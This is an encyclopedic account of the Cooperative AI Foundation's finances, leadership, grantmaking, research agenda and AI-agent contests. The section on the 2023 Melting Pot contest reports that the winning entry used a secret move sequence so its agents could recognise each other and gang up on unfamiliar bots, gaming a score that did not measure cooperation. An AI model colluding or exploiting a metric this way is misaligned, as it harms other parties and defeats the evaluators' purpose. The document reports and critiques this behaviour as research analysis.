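# The Cooperative AI Foundation's annual reports on grants, research and field-building

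## The foundation and the reports it publishes

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a British charity that funds and organises research on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems cooperate with each other and with people. It gives grants to university researchers, supports doctoral students, runs a summer school and contests, and does some research of its own. Like other charities in England and Wales, it must report to the regulator every year. It has also produced publications that the law does not require.

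An example from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates what the research is about. In heavy traffic, one car needs to cross several lanes. A second car could open a gap, but would do so only if the first passed straight through instead of staying in front. Both can benefit, but the gap stays closed unless the first car can make a promise that the second has reason to trust. The paper sorts the abilities these situations require into four groups. Each car has to understand what the other wants and believes, the two have to communicate, and at least one has to commit itself credibly. Some traffic problems also need institutions, such as a well-designed congestion charge, which no single driver can supply.

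The cars' interests partly agree and partly conflict, which makes this a mixed-motive setting. Dafoe and colleagues expected much research to address the easier case where everyone wants the same thing, and argued that the field also needed work on mixed motives, where trust and deception matter. They defined cooperative AI as research that tries to help "individuals, humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". They wanted a precise scope because they feared the term would otherwise become hard to distinguish from related ones such as "trustworthy AI".

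The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) explains its central term, cooperative intelligence, on its website as the skills that promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and concedes that researchers still have to work out exactly what those skills are. Some of them can do harm. A car that can commit to leaving a lane could also commit to never braking, and so force others out of its way. More generally, CAIF says that an agent that understands others well can deceive them better, and one that can commit to an agreement can also commit to a threat. It therefore looks for differential progress, meaning faster advances in abilities that help cooperation than in abilities that are equally useful for deception or coercion. CAIF also doesn't want AI systems to cooperate in every case. In its strategy for 2024, it wrote of learning to "control" cooperation rather than "encourage"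 it, because some cooperation between AI systems may be undesirable (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024).

The 2020 paper led to the creation of the $15 million foundation, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a web summary by GovAI, the research centre where Allan Dafoe then worked. A commentary in *Nature* announced the plan on 4 May 2021. An early page on the foundation's website carries a statement from the donor, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. The donor later renamed itself Polaris Ventures and then, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry, Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation became a company on 30 June 2021, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION (13485176)*, and a registered charity on 12 December 2022, according to the Charity Commission's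 *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF)'s stated mission is to support research that makes advanced AI better at cooperating, "for the benefit of all". It chooses work by importance, tractability and neglectedness (whether someone else would do the work anyway). It prioritizes improvements over the next ten to twenty years, or longer, that would have been unlikely without its support. That is a demanding standard, and the right one for judging the results CAIF publishes.

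### Who writes the reports and who checks them

The trustees' report is the only publication that the law requires from CAIF. The trustees, who are unpaid and are also the company's directors, are responsible for it. Each report covers a calendar year and combines a review of CAIF's work with its accounts. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, the review takes up nine pages and covers CAIF's aims, activities and plans, and the accounts take up nineteen.

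Only the accounts get an auditor's opinion. CAIF is small enough to be exempt from an audit under company law, but charity law requires one, and Griffin, a firm of chartered accountants in Exeter, carries it out. The auditors concluded that the 2024 accounts give a true and fair view of the charity's affairs. They also read the narrative pages for material conflicts with the accounts and had none to report, but wrote that they "do not express any form of assurance conclusion thereon". A reader can therefore rely more on the spending total than on the statement that a contest was a success. The Charity Commission marks CAIF's reporting as up to date and on time, but this doesn't assess the content of the reports.

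Small errors that don't affect the financial totals confirm that the text is only lightly edited. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* includes a talk at a 2024 conference in the year's work. The next report, which the trustees approved in July 2025, still lists an impact report as due "early in 2025", although it had come out in March. The auditors also missed a contradiction in the 2024 accounts, where one note describes the staff pension scheme as defined benefit and a later note describes it as defined contribution.

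CAIF published the impact report voluntarily, and it covers the foundation's work from its founding to the end of 2024. Tilli (2025), writing on behalf of the staff in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, described it as mainly a report on activities and the reasons for thinking they will matter. The seven highlights in her post also appear in nearly the same words in the trustees' report for 2024, so agreement between the two publications is not independent confirmation.

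Staff also write short posts on single programmes, such as a summer school or a change in the grant rules. These posts appear well before the yearly filing and give more detail, but nobody outside the foundation checks them.

CAIF has also filed accounts for 2025, according to the company-data page *Cooperative AI Foundation*, but the figures here come from the 2023 and 2024 filings and so end with 2024. For the impact report, the source is Tilli's summary, not the full text.

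### Where the money comes from and where it sits

OpenCharities' page *Cooperative Ai Foundation* shows three years of data from the charity register side by side. Its income and spending figures match the rounded ones in the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*.

| Year | Income | Spending | Reserves at year end | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £2,423,943 | £91,509 | £2,459,138 | 3 |
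| 2023 | £1,970,726 | £2,345,257 | £2,084,607 | 5 |
| 2024 | £2,368,177 | £1,731,887 | £2,720,897 | 6 |

CAIF spent very little in 2022. Its spending jumped in 2023, then fell in 2024 entirely because grants dropped from £1.81 million to £1.03 million. CAIF's direct spending on staff, events and other work of its own nearly doubled over the same year, from £354,771 to £683,843.

Almost all of CAIF's income comes from one source. In 2024 it received £2,368,177, of which £2,360,012 (99.7 per cent) was donations, £7,038 was event funding and £1,127 was sundry income. The trustees recorded a payment of $3.0 million from Macroscopic Ventures for that year, which at 2024 exchange rates accounts for all or nearly all of the donations. The payment was one instalment of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. That commitment and the 2022 income of £2.4 million (about $3 million) add up to nearly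 the original $15 million, so the commitment may be the balance of the founding pledge. The 2023 payment was also an instalment, so the four years end in 2026 at the latest.

At the end of 2024, CAIF had £3,964,133 in the bank and reserves of £2,720,897. The reserves figure is the cash minus £1,287,982 that CAIF owed within a year, plus £44,746 of prepayments and equipment. Nearly all of the amount owed was "accruals and deferred income", which covers costs counted but not yet paid and income received early. The accounts do not break this down, but it probably includes unpaid grants, since CAIF normally counts a grant as spent when it makes the offer. At the end of 2022, by contrast, CAIF had reserves of £2.46 million but only £201,436 in the bank, because most of the money it had booked as income did not arrive until 2023.

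The trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) want reserves to cover at least three months of general operating costs, which they put at about £150,000 for 2024. Actual reserves were eighteen times as large, which the trustees called "way in excess" of the policy, and would have covered about nineteen months of spending at that year's rate, including grants. This comparison is fairer than the one in the 2023 report, where CAIF set the minimum at £25,000, less than three months of staff costs (about £41,000), and compared it with cash instead of reserves. The new minimum is close to three months of CAIF's average 2024 spending excluding grants, or about £176,000.

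A large reserve is sensible for a charity with a single donor, but it is harder to see why CAIF kept all of it out of interest-bearing accounts in both years. Each percentage point of interest on the 2024 balance would have brought in roughly £40,000 a year.

### How CAIF measures success

The trustees judged 2023 mainly by whether CAIF had completed its planned tasks, which they thought was the right method for a new organisation in a young field. Their report lists ten tasks, of which seven were complete, two were in progress and one, a fellowship programme, was on hold. The list for 2024 has eleven tasks, nine of them complete. By then the trustees spoke of assessing "short-term execution success", and they used participant surveys and review meetings to assess events.

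CAIF's reason for going no further is that its work takes years to have effects. Tilli points out that many of the research projects it has funded are still running. The reason is a good one as far as it goes, since a doctoral student CAIF selected in the autumn of 2024 could not be expected to have changed the field by the end of that year.

Completing a task is still weak evidence of a good result. The launch of a new grant process is marked complete in the 2024 list, yet grants of every kind came to £1.03 million that year, against a plan of up to £1.57 million. Surveys are somewhat better evidence, since they can show organisers whether an event ran well and whether people left with new plans or more motivation. In the 2024 summer school, 74 per cent reported more motivation to work in the field. But surveys cannot show what the same people would have done otherwise, which is the comparison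 CAIF's own standard requires, and students who apply to a summer school on cooperative AI are already interested in it. It will also be hard to say whether research that CAIF supported has given AI systems more cooperative intelligence as long as the term lacks a full definition.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) could assess its work without waiting twenty years. It could count how many summer-school students still work on cooperation two years later, or follow the applicants it narrowly turned down alongside those it funded. It could also use as milestones the steps in its theory of change, which is its account of how its activities should lead to the results it wants. In its 2024 report, CAIF names three pathways: building capacity through grants, events and training; strengthening the field's foundations by getting researchers to agree on definitions and open questions; and gaining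 influence with governments, AI companies and other funders.

In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) described a plan to begin with a broad portfolio, learn what works, and then make "bolder bets on promising solutions". To choose those bets, CAIF needs to know which activities had useful effects, which a list of completed tasks doesn't show.

The trustees have recognised the need to measure outcomes but have been slow to do so. In the 2023 report they wrote that the theory of change would be the basis for measuring outcomes "from 2024 onwards". A year later they said they would use the impact report to begin tracking results against expectations from year to year. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* lists that report in March 2025 and no later one among the posts up to September 2026. With only one report, the trustees have not yet provided the year-to-year comparison they promised.

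### Changes at the top

CAIF's leadership has changed considerably for such a young organisation. Its chief operating officer left in May 2023, and by the end of that year Lewis Hammond and David Norman led it jointly. Hammond, who had been acting executive director, became research director, and Norman joined in November as managing director.

The board changed considerably in 2025. An archived 2021 page of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) names five prospective trustees, all of whom were still in office at the end of 2024. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, resigned in March 2025. In May, Dafoe handed the chair to Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, but stayed on as a trustee. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined the same month. Ruairi Donnelly left in June, and Jesse Clifton joined the same day. Clifton is a grantmaking officer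 at Macroscopic Ventures, CAIF's main donor, so the donor has an employee on the board that oversees CAIF's spending. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2020 paper with Dafoe, joined in October.

In 2026 the trustees sought a single chief executive. The Cooperative AI Foundation's advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, describes CAIF's position more candidly than either trustees' report. It says that AI agents were entering society much sooner than the founders had expected in 2021, so CAIF might have to change what it does, what it studies and even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means". The new chief executive would have to set out a compelling theory of change and build "a diversified funding base". The four-year commitment from Macroscopic Ventures was due to end by 2026. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced the appointment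 of Brigit Goebelbecker on 8 September. She had spent two years working on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. She was to start in October 2026, and Hammond would continue as research director.

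## How research grants are chosen and paid for

At the end of 2023, CAIF opened a call for research proposals with four deadlines, from January to October 2024. It wanted to decide faster and to give researchers several chances to apply within a year. The call brought in more applications than CAIF's staff could handle and led to only three grants, so CAIF redesigned the process in December 2024.

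### The path of an application

Every applicant in 2024 had to submit a full proposal. CAIF's technical staff screened and reviewed each proposal, then decided whether to send it to outside experts for further review. Proposals that passed review went to the Grantmaking Committee, which relied on senior researchers from outside CAIF and recommended approval or rejection. The trustees made the final decision on large grants, and CAIF's executive team made it on small ones.

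The Cooperative AI Foundation lowered the boundary between large and small grants from £200,000 in its report for 2023 to £50,000 in its report for 2024, without explaining the change. Six of the nine amounts in the 2023 grant list were below £200,000, but only one, of £10,000, was below £50,000. Almost every research grant of the usual size therefore now needs the trustees' approval, although the executives can still approve other spending of up to £200,000.

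Cecilia Elena Tilli, who oversees grants at the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), described some departures from the planned process in *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, a post from December 2024. CAIF hired extra reviewers on contract because its staff could not keep up, and it sometimes had to find substitutes for committee members. From the third round, after feedback from the trustees, the committee met twice in each round. At the first meeting, it could overrule the staff's choice of which proposals to send for outside review. Each meeting added about a week to the process.

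### What CAIF looks for

Most of the guidance in *Research Grants 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) call that followed the redesign, fits under CAIF's general criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability, although the call doesn't use them as headings.

CAIF judges importance mainly by scale. It prefers work that could benefit very large numbers of people, such as tools for collective decision-making that could serve whole populations, or research on preventing the most severe conflicts involving AI systems. It gives coordination between self-driving vehicles as an example of work that is too narrow, so the lane-changing problem from the 2020 paper would now make a weak proposal. CAIF also thinks the worst failures occur between agents with different objectives, and gives less weight to settings where all agents share a goal. It generally won't consider work on aligning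 one AI system with one person.

CAIF says it is unlikely to fund work aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, because other funders will usually pay for that. It admits that it is often hard to judge how neglected a piece of work is.

CAIF gives applicants less guidance on tractability, or whether a project can make real progress on its problem. The closest rule is about cost-effectiveness, and CAIF regularly rejects proposals that cost too much for their expected impact. It also warns against theoretical work with assumptions so restrictive that the results are unlikely to apply to real advanced systems.

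Projects can last up to two years and must cost at least £10,000, with no fixed maximum. Universities can add up to 10 per cent of direct costs for overheads. When CAIF published the call, its past grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000.

### Awards in 2023 and 2024

In 2023, before the new process took effect, CAIF awarded £1,811,577. The trustees said this was above target, but printed the target as "USD £1.18 million". They probably meant pounds. The accounts record a $500,000 grant to Stanford University as £392,695, and at that exchange rate £1.18 million is $1.5 million, a likely figure for a budget set in dollars. The £1.57 million that the trustees allowed for 2024 also converts to a round figure, $2 million. If the 2023 target was £1.18 million, CAIF exceeded it by 54 per cent.

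The success rate was much lower in the first year of the new process. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's report for 2024, a little more than 350 applications led to three awards worth £657,000, a success rate of just under 0.9 per cent. CAIF had asked two more applicants to revise proposals worth about £170,000 in total, and funding both would have raised the rate to about 1.4 per cent.

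The low acceptance rate is a poor measure of how strict CAIF was with serious proposals. A large majority of applications were outside its scope, which CAIF had deliberately described as broadly as it could, and many of the rest did not match its priorities. CAIF has not published the number of applications within scope, which would be a more useful denominator.

The three awards came to 42 per cent of the £1.57 million allowance, which seems to have covered fellowships, contests and small grants as well. All grants together came to 65 per cent of it. The trustees had made the plan depend on receiving enough good proposals, but CAIF treated the shortfall as its own failure to attract them. CAIF funded one of the three winning proposals after a revision and attached conditions to the other two.

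### How the accounts count a grant

The 2024 accounts record £1,028,238 in grants, £371,238 more than the total of the three awards in the trustees' narrative. Most of the difference comes from doctoral fellowships and payments to partner programmes, which were not part of the research call.

| Grants in the 2024 accounts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Universities of Michigan and Washington, and Harvard University | £678,818 |
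| PhD fellowships | £278,142 |
| MATS Research, a training programme | £54,544 |
| Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems | £14,533 |
| MLChallenges | £1,495 |
| Conference attendance | £706 |
| **Total** | **£1,028,238** |

The Charity Commission's register lists another figure for the year, £750,100, because it includes only grants to institutions, not the fellowships.

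That still leaves a gap of £21,818 between the £678,818 for the three universities and the £657,000 in the narrative. CAIF doesn't explain the gap, which is probably due to exchange rates. It made the awards in dollars, and their total of $854,705 equals £657,000 at about $1.30 to the pound and £678,818 at about $1.26. Both rates are within the pound's trading range in 2024. CAIF also lost £75,637 from currency movements in 2023 and gained £38,918 in 2024.

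CAIF records the full amount of an unconditional grant as spending in the year it makes the offer, even if the university will spend the money over several years. Harvard's 2024 grant runs until 2027, but all of it counts as 2024 spending. CAIF records a conditional grant as spending only once the recipient has met the conditions, and until then lists it as a commitment in the notes to its accounts. Annual grant spending therefore mostly measures new promises, and a fall in one year does not mean that researchers received less cash.

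CAIF recorded all three university grants as 2024 expenses, although two had conditions. Presumably the applicants met the conditions before the year ended, or CAIF didn't regard them as conditions in the accounting sense. CAIF correctly left the £170,000 for the two revisions out of the accounts because it had not yet offered the money.

Two amounts in the 2023 accounts are harder to reconcile with the list of grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) keeps on its website. The accounts list £194,277 for Cornell University. At the exchange rate used for Stanford, that is almost exactly twice the $123,682 on the website, so the website may show only half of the grant, or one of the figures may be wrong. The accounts also list £308,855 for Carnegie Mellon University, whose grant dates from 2021 according to the website. The 2023 amount was probably a later part of that grant or an extension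 of it. If it was a later part, some of the "new" awards that took CAIF past its 2023 target were not entirely new.

### What the money paid for

CAIF granted Carnegie Mellon $500,000 from 2021 to 2025 to set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. This grant and Stanford's are the two largest research grants that CAIF lists. The lab studies the decision theory and game theory that advanced AI agents would need in order to cooperate, and how to avoid catastrophic failures between them. It also runs workshops, online seminars and visits. AI agents pose new problems for this theory because people can copy, inspect or simulate them. The research agenda for a joint funding call that CAIF helped launch in 2026 cites a 2023 paper by Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld on this point. The citation shows that the work has influenced CAIF's field, though CAIF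 is not an independent judge of it.

Wolfram Barfuss at the University of Bonn received €172,000 to study when learning agents start to cooperate without being designed to. His project uses large public-goods games, in which everyone gains if enough players contribute, but each player does better by leaving it to others. Climate policy has the same structure. The project led to the paper *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, which as of December 2024 was forthcoming in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

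Harvard's $213,707 grant, which runs from 2024 to 2027, funds work that is closer to practical use. Finale Doshi-Velez and her team want to help people negotiate in humanitarian crises, where several parties may have to form and re-form coalitions over many rounds. Researchers often model such situations as games in which the players look for the best coalition. The Harvard team wants to account for the repeated rounds and for humanitarian goals. It plans to have AI agents learn strategies for forming coalitions, while language models extract the important facts from case files. It will then test the method with members of the public in invented scenarios and with working negotiators. The project was still under way in July 2025, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) listed no publications from it.

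Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University received a smaller grant of 639,830 Swedish kronor (about £49,000) to develop ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce others. CAIF's aim of differential progress depends on such measurements, because without them nobody can tell whether research has mainly helped cooperation or coercion.

### What CAIF changed for 2025

Tilli's post contains some of the most useful self-criticism CAIF has published. Tilli found that detailed feedback to rejected applicants often backfired. Applicants with weak proposals took almost any comment as encouragement and applied again, while several with promising ideas had not reapplied, even though CAIF had encouraged them. Reviewers also spent a lot of time on proposals that were unlikely to be funded, because staff advanced any application they had doubts about rejecting.

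This work took senior staff away from CAIF's other activities. The accounts don't show how much the work cost. They record only £2,730 of direct grantmaking expenses for 2024, because staff pay is listed separately and most outside experts gave their time for free. The £49,637 that CAIF spent on consulting may include pay for the contract reviewers.

For 2025, CAIF replaced the broad scope with a list of research areas and told applicants to choose at least one. Applicants would first send a proposal of no more than two pages, and only those with the best proposals would write a full one. They would get comments before the decision and could revise their plans in response. CAIF hoped this would turn more of the promising ideas into projects it could fund without lowering its standards. To make time for the exchange, it planned two rounds a year instead of four.

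CAIF also added an early-career track for projects of up to £100,000 and twelve months, done mainly by one person. Reviewers of these applications consider both the value of the project and how much the grant would help a promising researcher's career.

Another change gave CAIF's staff more power by having them make the final recommendations to the trustees. Outside advisers would review the shortlist and the proposed awards, and could submit their own recommendations. CAIF's reason was accountability, since the advisers had other jobs and changed from round to round, which gave them little chance to learn from earlier decisions. However, fewer people now shape the outcome, which CAIF had set up the committee to avoid. The lower threshold for trustees' approval partly offsets this. Outside review still matters for conflicts of interest, because CAIF's own advisers, affiliates and contractors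 can apply for grants.

The most debatable change was to reject more proposals early, which seems odd for a funder that couldn't find enough good ones. CAIF argued that reviewers have limited time, and that doubtful proposals take up time they could spend improving strong ones. It expected to cut early-stage effort by about 40 per cent and lose very few good projects, since exceptional ones are usually easy to recognise. That is plausible, but CAIF gave no evidence for it. It could test this with little extra work by sending a small random sample of rejected two-page proposals for full review.

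### Whether the changes worked

CAIF seems to have made more grants in 2025. By July it had listed four that were not among the 2024 awards and said four more would follow, compared with three from the entire 2024 call. Besides Hatz's project, the list included $150,974 for New York University, where Eugene Vinitsky is studying how agents can adapt quickly to unfamiliar partners. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, received £74,344 to study how AI systems might acquire goals such as spite. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute received 373,000 kronor to study the risks that interacting AI agents pose to international security.

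These four grants were also much smaller, totalling roughly £265,000 at mid-2025 exchange rates. That is about £66,000 each, compared with an average of £219,000 for the 2024 awards. Whether the total amount awarded rose depends on the other four grants. The redesign may not account for all of the grants. The New York project is dated from 2024, so it could be one of the two revisions left over from that year, and CAIF did not say whether every grant came through the open call.

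The early-career track had produced one award by then, to Hatz, an associate professor who leads a working group. CAIF had expected most applicants to be within two or three years of finishing a doctorate. It also allowed somewhat more senior applicants, so the award may not have broken the rules, but a single grant to someone at her career stage is weak evidence that the track was reaching new researchers. CAIF has not published the number of applications for 2025 or the share within scope, which would be the most direct evidence of whether the clearer guidance helped.

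CAIF may not have held a second round in 2025. In July it said it would soon announce a new one, but its blog lists no further call for research proposals until June 2026.

### The $10 million joint call

Lewis Hammond, research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), announced up to $10 million for research on the safety of large populations of interacting AI agents in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, published on 11 June 2026. The call was far larger than any CAIF had run before, and its maximum is nearly twelve times the value of CAIF's three research awards from 2024. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder; and Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

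The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the terms. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory or focused work, or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious projects, over one or two years. Universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply. Companies could take part but not lead, and independent researchers needed a nonprofit to manage the money. The funders judge proposals on scientific quality, feasibility, the team and cost, among other things. They also consider whether a market or coordination failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves, which is close to the foundation's own test of neglectedness.

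Schmidt Sciences manages the call, and each funder can add its own conditions. Schmidt Sciences limits overheads to 10 per cent on the projects it pays for, as CAIF did in 2025. Google.org requires recipients to release code under an open licence within three months of creating it. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions*, applicants who refuse can still receive money from the other funders. The published terms set a single deadline in August and do not mention a short first proposal, so the two-stage process that CAIF introduced in 2025 does not seem to have continued.

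The joint call's scope is also narrower than CAIF's own. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* excludes AI tools whose main purpose is to help people cooperate, which would rule out Harvard's negotiation project. It also excludes purely conceptual or policy work and simple games, unless the researchers have a credible way to extend their results to realistic AI agents. Bonn's public-goods games might not meet that condition. If CAIF moves most of its grant money into joint calls like this one, it will need another way to pay for such projects.

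CAIF's share of the $10 million is not public. Neither its announcement nor Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) breaks down the total by partner. CAIF probably isn't paying most of it, since $10 million is more than four times its total spending in 2024. The partners expected to name the recipients in autumn 2026.

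## The research agenda and the contests

CAIF's aim of differential progress is hard to put into practice because most of the skills it studies have both good and bad uses. In *Melting Pot Contest*, an analysis of CAIF's 2023 contest, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) therefore aimed to favour cooperative skills only "to the extent that this is possible". Their working definition of cooperative intelligence was an agent's ability to achieve its own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many environments and with many different partners. They defined social welfare as the total of what everyone in a game earns. An extortionist could be very good at achieving its goals and still do badly by this definition.

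In its 2025 grant call, the Cooperative AI Foundation prioritized understanding and evaluating the capabilities and propensities that matter for cooperation. A capability is something a system can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Differential progress requires understanding both. For example, a test might show that an agent can persuade people, but not whether it tends to do so honestly.

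Another research area of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is incentives for self-interested agents. It covers rules of interaction that still work with very large numbers of agents, and infrastructure that supports norms and commitments. CAIF doesn't expect to fund projects in this area that give all agents the same rewards, or that depend on controlling how everyone designs their agents. This restriction is sensible because competing companies will build many of the agents that have to deal with each other.

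### Three kinds of failure

CAIF published its flagship research report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), in February 2025, later than planned. The trustees' report for 2023 included it in the plans for 2024, but it was still in progress at the end of that year. The research report sorts the ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. It has 44 authors from universities, AI companies and nonprofits, not all of whom endorse every claim.

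The classification begins with whether people want the agents to cooperate. If they do, and the agents share a goal, a failure to cooperate is called miscoordination. If the agents' goals differ but partly overlap, it is called conflict. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for any other. Overfishing a shared lake is a conflict in this sense, even if nobody fights. If people want the agents to compete, as they usually do when agents set prices for rival sellers, cooperation is the failure, called collusion.

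Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill. For example, an AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, and a more capable assistant would only do this faster.

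Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | How it can cause trouble |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have information that others lack, and may use it to deceive them |
| Network effects | A small change in a few agents or connections alters how the whole group behaves |
| Selection pressures | Training, or people's choice of which agents to use, favours bad behaviour |
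| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other set off feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, so they miss gains for both sides |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Connected agents give attackers new openings |

An experiment with simulated driving illustrates miscoordination. The researchers gave extra training to two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model from OpenAI. One copy learned American rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle through, and the other learned Indian conventions, under which they move left. Another model described each traffic scene to both copies, which then chose what to do. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5 per cent), compared with 2 of 40 (5 per cent) for models without the extra training.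 The experiment involved two of the seven risk factors, because neither copy had information about the other's rule and training had given them incompatible rules.

The researchers built the incompatibility into the models, so the high failure rate is not surprising. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower point that each model could pass a driving test in its own country and still be dangerous in traffic with the other. Of the report's thirteen case studies, only three are new experiments, including this one, while seven come from earlier research and three from real events. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need methods to find out how likely and how severe these failures are.

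They also argue that making every AI system faithful to its user would not be enough, since two faithful agents can still conflict if their users want different things. This helps explain why CAIF generally won't fund work on aligning one system with one person.

### The EU Code of Practice

In 2024 CAIF presented a shortened draft of the risks report to the drafters of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary way for AI companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, according to their statement in *AI Act Documents*. CAIF joined the working groups on classifying risks and on reducing them. CAIF's trustees wrote in their annual report for 2024 that later drafts included most of CAIF's additions on multi-agent risks.

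This claim is hard to verify. The trustees referred to drafts and did not list the additions, so a reader cannot count how many remain in the final text of July 2025. Other participants may also have proposed similar changes. The final text, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might cause such a risk alone or in combination with others, which could cover CAIF's concerns.

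However, the final rules on serious incidents still centre on single models. A company that signs the code must report which of its models was involved and analyse how that model's outputs led to the harm. It must also describe the chain of events, so it could mention other companies' agents. But if several agents each behaved acceptably and caused harm only in combination, each company might lack the information to explain what happened. Getting multi-agent risks onto the code's list of risks would be an achievement for a charity of CAIF's size, but it would not solve this problem.

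### Melting Pot, 2023

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) ran its Melting Pot contest with Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for NeurIPS 2023, a large AI conference. The contest was meant for agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. According to CAIF's *Cooperative AI Contest* (2023), the organisers offered $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 in computing credits.

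Each team prepared agents for four simple video games. In one of them, Clean Up, seven players can pick apples or do the less rewarding work of cleaning a river that the orchard depends on. Teams could practise in the games as much as they liked, but in the final test their agents played alongside bots they had not encountered in training. The practice scenarios included bots that always cooperated, bots that never did, and bots that cooperated until another player had failed to cooperate once or twice, then retaliated for the rest of the game. The final test used variations on these types.

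A team's agents were in the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. This matters because a single agent that takes too much of a shared resource may do little harm, while a group of such agents can ruin it for everyone.

A team's score was the average number of points its own agents earned. If three of them earned 10, 10 and 4 points, the score was 8, whatever the bots earned. The organisers then rescaled the scores against baselines, which were existing agents used for comparison, so that the worst baseline scored 0 and the best scored 1.

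More than 600 people took part, and 23 teams entered the final evaluation, which had 51 new scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues report that eight of these teams beat the best baseline. The winning team wrote fixed rules by hand for each game instead of training its agents.

These rules, set out in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, included a way for the team's agents to recognise each other. In a game about claiming territory, each agent began with the same series of moves. If a neighbour didn't make these moves, the agents treated it as an outsider and tried to get close enough to attack it. The agents thus cooperated with each other against strangers, whom they were supposed to get along with.

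This was possible because the score did not match the definition of cooperative intelligence. Trivedi and colleagues had chosen scenarios in which agents could do well while promoting everyone's welfare, but agents could also do well without promoting it. High-scoring teams often left the bots badly off. The top two teams also owed their places to a few games and did poorly in others. The organisers had not expected trained agents to exploit the difference between teammates and bots, and had not planned for hand-written rules.

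In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated each entry's abilities from its results and from labels for the cooperative skills each scenario required. The top entries were more likely to score highly where a scenario required none of these skills, and some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating. The contest was therefore more useful as a test of the scoring method than as a ranking of cooperative agents. In their report for 2023, the trustees marked the contest complete without giving any results.

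Trivedi and colleagues concluded that a future contest should rank teams game by game, use more varied final scenarios, and measure how everyone else fares.

### Concordia, 2024

The next contest used agents based on language models. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, the contest's main goal was to build a community of researchers, and its second was to find out which designs cooperate well. Concordia, a software framework from Google DeepMind, works like a tabletop role-playing game. Agents describe in words what they want to do, and a game-master program determines what happens.

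*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the five settings. Friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over prices, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants in a reality show play a series of games about trust. In the fifth, workers decide whether to strike. A strike raises wages for everyone if enough workers join, but each worker can earn money in the meantime by staying at work.

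All teams had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2, so that richer teams could not win by paying for a better one. They submitted only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations or enforce rules. After a practice phase, the organisers tested the entries with unfamiliar partners in 14 new scenarios, where the entries were again sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority.

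The organisers rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest possible result in that scenario and 1 the highest. They ranked the entries with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The leading entries then played each other to decide the winner. Smith and colleagues give the number of these finalists as both five and six. The organisers also set a stricter condition for most scenarios than in Melting Pot: an agent should do well if, and only if, it finds opportunities for mutual gain.

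Twenty-five teams submitted an agent for the final evaluation, and 15 of those agents (60 per cent) beat the best baseline, according to CAIF's post on the contest. The trustees' report for 2024 gives the result less clearly, as "878 submissions from 197 participants, out of which 15 performed better" than the best baseline. The 878 were attempts, but the wording could be misread as 15 participants or as 15 of the 878 submissions, which would be less than 2 per cent.

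| | Melting Pot (2023) | Concordia (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 600 | 197 |
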